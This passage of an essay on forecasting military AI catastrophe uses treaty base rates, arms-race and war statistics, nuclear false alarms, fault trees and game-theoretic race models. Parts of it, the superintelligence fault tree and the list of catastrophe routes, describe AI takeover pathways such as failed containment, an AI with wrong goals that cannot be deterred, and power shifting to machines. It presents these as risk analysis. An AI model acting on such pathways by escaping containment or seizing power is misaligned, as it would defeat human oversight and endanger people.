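The choice of starting date also affects the estimate. The same convention last gained a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Counting only the 23 years since then gives a 4.0% chance of a new binding protocol next year. But the convention dates from 1980, and states added or strengthened protocols in 1995, 1996 and 2003. Three successes in 46 years give (3 + 1)/(46 + 2), or 8.3%. Starting the count just after the last success always gives a lower probability than including it, so the forecaster should have a reason for starting there. Here there is a fairly good reason, since relations between the big powers were much warmer in 1995 than they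 are now.

### How earlier weapons limits fared

A treaty can exist without achieving cooperative control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has reduced past catastrophic risks, citing mainly treaties on nuclear weapons and missile defence. The table below lists those treaties alongside a few other well-known limits. The list is short, and a forecaster with more time should extend it.

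| What the treaty limited | In force | On-site inspection | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships (Washington Naval Treaty) | 1923–1936 | No | Japan gave notice and the treaty lapsed |
| Missile defences (ABM Treaty) | 1972–2002 | No | The United States withdrew |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975 | No | The Soviet Union kept a large secret programme |
| Medium-range land-based missiles (INF Treaty) | 1988–2019 | Yes, for the first 13 years | The United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating |
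| Long-range nuclear weapons (START I) | 1994–2009 | Yes | It ran its full term |
| Chemical weapons | Since 1997 | Yes, including private plants | Syria used them after joining |
| Lasers designed to blind | Since 1998 | No | No confirmed use in war |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START) | 2011–2026 | Yes, until 2020 | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired |

Arms limits that other countries can check have usually come long after the weapons themselves. Germany first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and the treaty that provides for inspections of chemical plants took effect 82 years later. The first treaty that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear missile sites took effect 43 years after Hiroshima. Limits on battleships came faster, 17 years after the launch of HMS *Dreadnought* set off the race to build them. States agreed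 to ban blinding lasers before armies had used them much, but this was easier because few generals thought they needed them, whereas generals do think they need drones.

Five of the eight treaties have ended, after 13, 30, 31, 15 and 15 years. That is five endings in 104 treaty-years, which gives a hazard rate (the probability that a treaty ends in a given year if it has not already ended) of about 4.8%. Including the 108 years that the other three treaties have lasted so far lowers the rate to 2.4%. The higher rate is probably the better guide for the United States, China and Russia, because all five treaties that ended limited the forces of a few named rivals. Even at 4.8% a year, a treaty has a 91% chance of surviving two years. Getting a limit into force looks much harder than keeping it for the two years the criteria require.

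A treaty's staying in force is also weak evidence that its limits held. The ban on biological weapons has been in force for 51 years, but for much of that time one of its main parties was violating it on a huge scale. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so the other parties could not prove the violation.

The forecaster cannot use the list to estimate how often attempts at arms control succeed, because it leaves out the failures. The disarmament conference of the early 1930s ended without a treaty, and the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control was never adopted. A base rate for success would need all such attempts in the denominator. The yearly count of the Geneva talks avoids this problem because it counts the failed years.

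But the list does show that few treaties meet the full criteria. Only the chemical weapons treaty binds the United States, China and Russia and sends inspectors to all three. Even that treaty might have failed the criteria in some years, such as 2018, when Britain accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, which Russia denied. If one treaty in eight meets the criteria, a 28 to 46% chance of a treaty by 2038 becomes a 3 to 6% chance of cooperative control. Agreements outside the UN forum would raise this estimate, and the requirement that the limits also cover nuclear command would lower it. It is a crude first guess for the branch, but readers can trace how it was made.

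### How often arms races end in war

Political scientists have tried for decades to count how often arms races lead to war, and their disagreements show how much a base rate depends on definitions. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes, in which states threatened or used force but might still stop short of war, and compared how many became wars with and without an arms race between the two sides. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the comparison with different coding for major powers between 1816 and 1970. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several race measures on several sets of disputes. The table shows one of those combinations, Diehl's race measure applied to 257 disputes.

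| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

(Anyone checking Diehl's counts may come across a version with two cells swapped, which gives 3 of 13 and 9 of 73. Only the counts in the table match the percentages in his abstract.)

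To identify a race, Wallace smoothed each side's military growth over time and multiplied the two rates. The product was meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly, but it can also be high when one side is arming much faster than the other. Two countries that each grow by 10% a year score 100, and so do two that grow by 25% and 4%, although only the first pair is racing. Diehl and other critics also objected that Wallace had split the world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries. If three allies fight three enemies, this method counts a single breakdown of peace as nine wars, and if most of the nine pairs had been arming beforehand, the link between races and war looks very strong.

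Diehl concluded that there was no real relationship, but with only 12 races he was unlikely to detect one unless it was very strong. A standard 95% interval around 3 in 12 runs from about 9% to 53%. Sample found a positive and statistically significant link with every race measure and set of disputes she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

Diehl and Sample reach different conclusions, but they give nearly the same chance that a dispute becomes a war after an arms race, at 25% and 26% respectively. They differ more on disputes without a race, where the rates are 14% and 8%. A forecaster who needs a number for the racing branch can start at about a quarter, and has reason to be wary of the 82% figure.

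Diehl also reports that almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. Most wars occurred without a race because most disputes did, but the rate of war was still higher after a race, so the figure doesn't show that races are safe. The remaining share, roughly 23%, is the proportion of wars that followed a race, and it is a common mistake to read such a figure as the probability that a race leads to war.

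The rate also depends on how long after a dispute the researcher keeps counting wars. Sample found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had coded as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years. If, hypothetically, three of Diehl's nine peaceful cases were like this, his rate would double from 25% to 50%. A forecast that runs to 2040 should count wars over a window of years, since a government that backs down in one crisis may fight in the next.

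### From disputes to wars

These rates apply to a single dispute, but the tree uses the chance of war over the whole period. If disputes are independent, the 26% rate gives a 46% chance of war over two disputes and 60% over three. The 8% rate gives 16% and 23%. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many serious disputes the rivals will have, and an arms race might change that number as well.

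It could do so in either direction. According to the theory of deterrence, arming prevents disputes from starting because a rival expects to lose too much by attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals would have four serious disputes in a decade without a race and only one with it. Their chance of war would be 29% without the race and 26% with it, even though each dispute during the race was three times as likely to lead to war. Studies that begin with disputes cannot detect this effect, because they leave out the years without disputes, when deterrence may have worked.

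Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with the problem by identifying arms races without looking at disputes. They studied pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and found that a race made both disputes and wars more likely. Benmelech and Monteiro, two economists, study deterrence through the cost of war and find that even sharp increases in military spending deter only a little more. So the invented case above is possible, but the evidence is against it.

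The studies are weaker evidence on whether arms races *cause* wars, because rivalry could produce both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that researchers should stop repeating the count and test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. A forecaster can use the correlation without knowing what explains it, but a government that wants to know whether ending a race would make it safer needs to know whether the race itself raises the risk of war.

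Quantitative studies can also miss races. They usually look for a "mutual military build-up", in which both sides' forces or spending grow quickly, but this doesn't show whether either side is reacting to the other. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou illustrate the problem with Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey. The two fought four wars, yet some researchers found no build-up in their history. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered two dreadnoughts, and Greece ordered its own. The Greek ships were due later, so the Greek prime minister and a senior staff officer seriously explored attacking first. Then the First World War began, and Britain kept the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. A table of counts might record this as a race without a war or as no race, and either entry would leave out how close the two countries came to war.

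For the United States, China and Russia, the most important qualification is that Sample's link between arms races and war among major powers holds only before 1945, according to a literature review by Nioutsikos and colleagues. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason. Data for the whole period since 1816 give about a 26% chance that a dispute during an arms race leads to war. Counting only nuclear-armed rivals would give a far lower figure, because they have fought few wars and none that destroyed a country. I don't expect more data to settle which figure to use, because the data would have to come from wars that everybody is trying to avoid.

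The same tables give a rough starting figure for arms racing. A race was under way in 28% of Wallace's disputes, 14% of Diehl's and 21% of Sample's. With 3 to 6% for cooperative control, that leaves 66 to 83% for limited competition. But the criteria for racing refer to spending on military AI, and a new kind of spending can grow by 25% a year much more easily than a whole defence budget can. This is a good reason to raise the figure for racing, perhaps by a lot.

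### Nuclear weapons and false alarms

Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war once it has killed a thousand people in battle, but the threshold for the catastrophe branch is a million deaths. One way to estimate the chance of something that much worse is to look at the record of nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945.

Under Laplace's rule, 81 years without nuclear use imply a 1/83 chance, or 1.2%, of use in the next year. Jeffreys' version gives 0.6%. The chances of at least one use in the 14 years to the end of 2040 are 15% and 8% respectively. As with the treaties, these counts start just after the last event. Including 1945 gives one year with nuclear use in 82 and doubles Laplace's figure for the next year to 2.4%. The case for leaving 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb then and it did not have to fear retaliation.

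None of these numbers is the probability of a military AI catastrophe. A single nuclear strike on a ship at sea would end the run of years without a nuclear strike but kill far fewer than a million people, and a nuclear exchange could begin without AI being involved. Wars can also kill a million people without nuclear weapons. On common estimates, at least three wars since 1945 killed that many within two years, in Korea, in Biafra and in the Congo after 1998, though historians dispute the figures for the last two. Three such wars in 81 years give a probability of (3 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 4.8%, for a new one next year, and 47% by the end of 2040.

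So one forecaster starts from 15% and another from 47%, and both can defend their choice of reference class. The nuclear record fits better if the main danger is a failure of deterrence between great powers, and the record of very large wars if the danger is that AI spreads to every army and is used in wars that would happen anyway. Both forecasters then have to lower their figure, because the forecast counts only catastrophes that AI helped cause. The one who chose large wars has to lower it more, because hunger and disease caused much of the death toll in Biafra and the Congo. This adjustment may or may not bring the two estimates closer together.

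False alarms seem to offer more data than actual wars. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused more false warnings of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In January 1995, Russian operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alert reached President Yeltsin.

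A forecaster might multiply the yearly rate of alarms by the chance that one leads to war. Four alarms in 81 years is about 0.05 a year. None of the four led to war, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/6 for the next one, and the product is 0.8% a year. If historians found 36 more alarms in an archive, none of which led to war, there would be 40 alarms in 81 years, with a chance of 1/42 each, and the estimate would be 1.2% a year. Ten times as many alarms would raise the estimate by less than half because, under this rule, the evidence that danger arises more often is largely offset by the evidence that the safeguards work.

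A near miss shows how an accident could happen and what stopped it, and for that purpose the details matter more than the count. An alarm that a technician dismisses in a minute is mostly reassuring, but one that reaches a president is not. In 1983, the safeguard was an officer who doubted a satellite warning. If an army replaced him with software that treated such warnings as real, 81 years without nuclear war would be poor evidence about the new system's safety. To estimate how such a change affects the risk, a forecaster needs a causal model of how an alarm leads to war.

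The record of years without nuclear war has another weakness as evidence, because a war that killed nearly everyone would have left hardly anyone to study the record. People who study it will therefore almost always find no such war. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The problem is smaller for a limited nuclear strike, since many people would have survived to record it.

### Whether the past applies at all

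The main objection to counting historical cases is that military AI is unlike every earlier weapon. Fujimoto and Benz list three differences from nuclear weapons, taken from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and doesn't need a large, visible industry like the one that makes warheads, although the data centres behind the most powerful models are visible. AI also changes so quickly that the systems a treaty covers may be out of use by the time negotiators finish it.

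They add verification as a fourth difference. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and Fujimoto and Benz think that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not mature enough to convince all the experts. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to check anything. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel and agree on standards, such as distinct hardware,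 that make military systems recognisable.

These are good reasons to lower the estimate for cooperative control, but the claim that AI is unlike every earlier weapon is overstated. Chemical weapons also come from a mostly private, civilian industry, and chlorine is used to clean drinking water, yet inspectors visit chemical plants. Cyber weapons are probably the closest match because they are digital, change quickly and often depend on private companies. No treaty bans or limits them. AI is new in combining all these difficulties, so a forecaster should probably set her estimate for control below her base rate, but she has no good reason to set it at zero.

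It is harder to say whether to raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger because racing makes countries and companies cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period in which nobody knows what a rival has is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. James Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or defend itself reliably against one, which is a reason to keep using the nuclear record. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless might attack even if it was mistaken, much as Greece considered attacking before the Ottoman dreadnoughts arrived.

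A forecaster who accepts this objection and thinks the past is only partly relevant can count each past year as less than a full year. If 81 years without nuclear use count half as much for a world with military AI, Laplace's rule gives 2.4% for the next year. If they count a tenth as much, it gives 9.9%, and if they don't count at all, it gives 50%. The last figure is implausible, and it comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely. That assumption has little effect when all 81 years are counted in full, but a forecaster who discards the historical record needs other evidence to replace it.

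Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as an analogy for AI, though they accept that no historical analogy captures AI fully. One of their reasons is that nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers successfully building trust and verification. That makes it useful for learning how to write a treaty, but it is a bad reason to choose a reference class, because selecting cases for their success makes success look more common than it is.

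Even a poor reference class constrains a forecaster. Someone who gives a binding treaty a 40% chance in 2027 is claiming that it is about six times as likely that year as Laplace's rule suggests, and it is fair to ask her what has changed. The diplomats' new mandate is a valid reason, but it runs until 2028. Someone who puts the yearly chance of nuclear use at one in a million has the opposite problem, since 81 years without nuclear use are far too few to support such a low number. She would need to explain why each way a nuclear war could start is so unlikely.

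## Building a probability from a chain of conditions

To estimate what changes when an army replaces a sceptical duty officer with software, a forecaster has to list the steps that would lead to the disaster and put a probability on each. Safety engineers have long done this for nuclear power stations, drawing the steps as a tree that can run in either direction.

An event tree starts from a cause and runs forward. Each fork shows what could happen next, and each route from start to end is one complete scenario. The tree with six ends, which splits the future by path and then by whether a catastrophe occurs, is an event tree.

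A fault tree starts from the disaster and runs backward. The analyst writes the disaster at the top, asks what could directly produce it, then asks the same about each answer, and stops when she reaches events whose probabilities she can estimate. Gates join the levels. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, so the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on the steps before it:

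P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. If they are independent, the easiest way is to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system has a 10% chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, that operators fail to dismiss such an alarm 20% of the time, and that a leader who hears of it launches 5% of the time. The AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1% a year. If there is also a 0.05% chance each year that a hacker's forged warning causes a launch, the OR gate gives 0.15%. Adding the probabilities gives almost the same answer when they are this small. It fails when they are large, since three independent routes at 40% each would add up to 120%, while the OR gate gives 78%.

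### Nuclear war by mistake

The best-known public fault tree for a nuclear war comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. At the top is a launch by the United States or Russia in the mistaken belief that the other has attacked. Deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches are outside the tree. (The figures below are from the June 2013 preprint, which differs in places from the journal version.)

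The American warning procedure runs in stages. When one sensor system reports a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor, usually a radar backing up a satellite, confirms the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If the evidence still looks strong, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to retaliate before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues treat the Russian procedure as equivalent.

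Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 first-stage conferences a year and either zero or two second-stage conferences. It has never held a third-stage conference, as far as is publicly known. The nearest Russian equivalent is the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995.

Three routes lead to the top event. In calm times, a second-stage false alarm must occur, go up to the third stage, and persuade a leader to launch. In a crisis, less is required, because a single first-stage alarm can reach the leader if nobody explains it in time. Third, a terrorist nuclear attack might look like an attack by the other country.

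Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms of each kind arrive at random, at a constant average rate. An OR gate then adds the rates, and an AND gate multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition. A rough version of the calm route can be worked out by hand. Six second-stage alarms in seven years is 0.86 a year, or about 32 over the 37 years to 2012. If none of the 32 went further, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/34 chance of doing so. One third-stage alert without a launch gives a 1/3 chance of a launch next time. The product is

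0.86 × 1/34 × 1/3 = 0.8% a year

The full model is more elaborate, but it also uses Laplace's starting assumption for both of these chances. In the hand calculation, the one-in-three chance that a leader launches is based on a single incident involving a Norwegian rocket.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range. They put the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%. The most likely value, 2%, comes from counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only crisis in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew a value for every input 10,000 times and calculated the yearly probability of war each time.

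| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | If leaders might believe an alarm in calm times | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of draws | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The mean is more than twice the median because a minority of draws have a very high risk. Someone who accepts the model and wants one number for next year should use the mean, since it weights every draw by how likely it is. The median is useful for describing the draws, but it ignores how high the highest risks are.

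The absence of a mistaken launch so far can do little to narrow this range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one would justify rejecting a model only if its best estimate of the risk were above 8% a year.

The tree is more convincing as a way to compare remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each country took its forces off alert half the time, the median would fall to 0.5%. Both comparisons could hold even if the 0.9% is badly wrong, since an error in the chance that a leader launches would affect all three figures in much the same way.

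### Where military AI would enter

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways an AI race could make nuclear war more likely, and nearly all of them fit into this tree. Uncertainty about who is ahead could make crises more common. Hostile AI could threaten command and control, which might mean more false alarms. Officers who rely too much on a machine's judgement would pass more alarms up to the leader, and a leader who relies too much on it would be more likely to launch. If a government let software decide on a launch, the last condition in the chain that depends on a human would disappear. Several states have given assurances against that, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

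Military AI could raise or lower the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when a leader runs out of time to decide. In the 2013 model, this chance is e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes operators need to explain a first-stage alarm and w is the number of minutes the leader has. With invented values of 2 for y and 10 for w, the chance is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If faster weapons halve the decision time to 5 minutes, it rises to 8.2%, twelve times as high. But if AI also helps operators explain an alarm in one minute instead of two, the chance returns to 0.7%. A forecaster who counts only one of these effects will misjudge the danger.

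### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used the same method for a disaster with no record at all. Their top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. Six conditions must all hold:

- such an AI can arise from a system that improves itself
- somebody builds the first self-improving system
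- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on its goals

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on these, because estimating them properly would have been a separate research project. Parts of the tree now look dated. One whole branch covers copying a human brain in software. Self-improvement was still a hypothesis when the tree was drawn, but Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the use of AI agents to build AI. Two features of the tree are still worth using.

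Most levels include an "other" branch for routes that nobody has thought of. A gate marked "AND/OR?" shows where Barrett and Baum did not know how the parts fit together. For example, designers might build four kinds of safety measure into a system without knowing whether any one would be enough or all four are necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the rest. If one working measure is enough, disaster requires all four to fail, and the chance is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four are necessary, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A forecaster who thinks the two structures equally likely would estimate 38%. She would learn more by finding out which gate is right than by refining the 30%.

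An arms race would affect several of the six conditions at once. Barrett and Baum mention a race between projects as a reason to launch a system before anyone has proved it safe. They also note that developers may leave out containment because they want their AI to gain a decisive advantage. A defence ministry would fund an AI project for roughly the same purpose. The review boards they suggest as a safeguard could overlook secret projects, which military projects often are.

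### The illustrative tree with numbers

The three paths defined earlier can now carry numbers. Every input in this example is invented. Suppose that cooperative control has a probability of 20%, limited competition 35% and arms racing 45%, and that each path has its own yearly hazard rate of catastrophe. Over the ten years from 2031 to 2040, a constant hazard rate h gives a cumulative risk of

1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

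because the world has to get through ten years in a row.

| Path | Probability of the path | Hazard rate per year | Risk over ten years | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative control | 20% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Limited competition | 35% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.35% |
| Arms racing | 45% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.77% |
| Total | 100% | | | 2.2% |

Each path's contribution is its probability times its ten-year risk. Arms racing accounts for about 80% of the total. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

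| Change | Total risk over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| Cooperative control doubles to 40%, and the other paths shrink in proportion | 1.8% |
| The hazard under cooperative control is ten times higher (0.5% a year) | 3.1% |
| The hazard under limited competition is ten times higher (1% a year) | 5.2% |
| The hazard under arms racing is ten times higher (4% a year) | 15.5% |
| The hazard under arms racing is ten times lower (0.04% a year) | 0.6% |

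Doubling the chance of a treaty that works would be a major diplomatic success, but here it changes the total by less than half a percentage point. With the original hazard rates, the total must lie between 0.5% and 3.9% whatever the path probabilities, because it is a weighted average of the three ten-year risks. Even the rough path probabilities from historical counts (about 5% for control, 74% for limited competition and 21% for racing) give 1.6%, which isn't far from 2.2%.

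The total depends most on the hazard under arms racing, which is also the input with the least evidence. Nobody has observed great powers racing with advanced military AI for even a decade, so the hazard could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. If it were as uncertain as the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, which ran from 0.02% to 7% a year, the total could be anywhere from 0.5% to 24%.

That holds because the range is wide and the branch has a large effect on the total. Barrett and colleagues were also very unsure about nuclear terrorism, but this made little difference to their result because even the high estimates were small compared with those for ordinary false alarms. A forecaster can find the input that matters most by varying each one across the range she finds believable, as in the table, and seeing how much the total changes.

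Treaties can still matter, and how much depends on how dangerous the race is. If the hazard under racing is 4% a year, doubling the chance of control cuts the total from 15.5% to 11.8%, a reduction almost nine times as large as before.

The example also simplifies by starting in 2031 and keeping each path fixed for the whole decade. A forecast covering everything up to 2040 would need to include the earlier years. Paths could also change partway through. Five years of racing followed by five of control would carry a risk of 1 − 0.996⁵ × 0.9995⁵, or 2.2%, well below the risk from a full decade of racing and well above that from a full decade of control.

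### How a chain goes wrong

Warning systems check satellite data against radar data because the two sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each wrongly reports an attack on one occasion in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both do so on one occasion in a million. Now suppose that the same AI program interprets both, and that one in ten of its mistakes about the satellite data comes with the same mistake about the radar data. Both are then wrong on one occasion in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Multiplying the two original error rates therefore understates the risk of a false alarm from both, and the understatement grows as an army gives more tasks to the same software.

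A conventional war can also make the conditions depend on one another. The American think tank Carnegie (2018) points out that nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their command systems sometimes share sites, and that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such targets in a conventional war. Barrett and colleagues note that in a crisis American procedure could treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A conventional strike on a shared warning radar would therefore deepen the crisis, remove a means of checking alarms and itself count as an alarm. Their model includes none of these links. It takes the chance of a crisis as an external input and treats its inputs as uncorrelated unless stated otherwise, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

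Leaving out branches also lowers the estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five routes from advanced AI to catastrophe: takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting it, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a slow transfer of power to machines. The five rest on different assumptions, so an argument against one does little to weaken the others. Only preventive war and some kinds of misuse resemble what military studies usually cover, and the fault tree for mistaken launches includes neither. Forecasters can account for missing routes by adding an "other" branch with a probability above zero. If a forecaster gets 2% from the routes she has listed and believes they cover about two-thirds of the risk, her total should be about 3%.

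A long chain can also make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic who breaks a catastrophe into ten steps and gives each 80% arrives at 11%. Telling the same story in five steps, again at 80% each, gives 33%. The error comes from judging each step on its own. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which often pushes it close to 1. In the superintelligence tree, the last condition is that nothing deters the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with a decisive advantage could not be deterred, and by that point in the chain the AI has one. If he is right, giving this condition 50% would wrongly halve the result.

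Forecasters can make the opposite mistake with an OR gate. Someone who splits one route into five and gives each a cautious-sounding 2% will reach nearly 10%. A useful check is to estimate the top event directly before looking at the calculated figure, then find which steps explain any gap.

Finally, readers can confuse yearly risk with cumulative risk. Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2% is for one year, while the illustrative tree's 2.2% is for ten, so the two estimates differ widely despite looking similar. A yearly risk of 2% means a risk of about 18% over a decade, whereas 2.2% over a decade is about 0.22% a year. As with the yearly chance of a treaty, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives too high a total, though the error is slight while the total is small. Multiplying by ten turns 0.4% a year into 4%, close to the correct 3.9%, but it turns 4% a year into 40%, when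 the correct figure is 33.5%.

### Where the conditional probabilities could come from

Forecasters still need a probability of catastrophe if there is a race, and history offers little evidence for one. Game theory is one possible source. The modeller specifies the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

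In the simplest version, two countries each decide whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for competing economies. If security depends on being ahead and safety work slows a country down, each country cuts safety to the lowest level it can tolerate.

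The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the winner would have a dangerous system on its hands, neither country wants to race unless it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one with a race and one without. If the reward stays at 4 but a race between both is worse than losing, say −1, the game becomes chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other gives way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such games for testing AI models, treats limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Each choice is reasonable, but the choice of game largely determines the answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the payoffs can't produce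 a probability.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that produces probabilities. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

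A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

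s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. More teams and more enmity therefore mean more danger. A larger μ means less, because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gains less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

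| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' strength usually raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Teams that don't know anyone's strength, including their own, have neither reason. But when enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for every team to know all teams' strengths than to know only its own. When μ is high and each team knows only its own strength, adding teams can slightly lower the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless winner becomes less likely.

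The 42% is unsuitable for the racing branch because it is the chance of disaster once somebody has finished the race, with no date attached. A disaster in the model also need not kill a million people or involve an army, and nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful because they give reasons to raise or lower an estimate from another source.

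### What changes when rivals can respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change their development speed at any moment, between 0 and 1, after seeing what the other has done. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. While the more capable firm is level with or behind safety research, there is no risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once that firm gets ahead, the hazard never falls as the gap widens, and usually rises.

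A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race as costly as the actual, changing hazard does. They find three regions.

| Effective hazard | What happens in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not |
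| Between that and (1 − g)α | Both racing and restraint are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint is an equilibrium, and an all-out race is not |

Restraint here means that the leader pauses or keeps pace with safety research while its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. Restraint depends on where they start, since a leader already far ahead of safety research may keep racing. Faster safety research, greater patience and greater danger all favour restraint.

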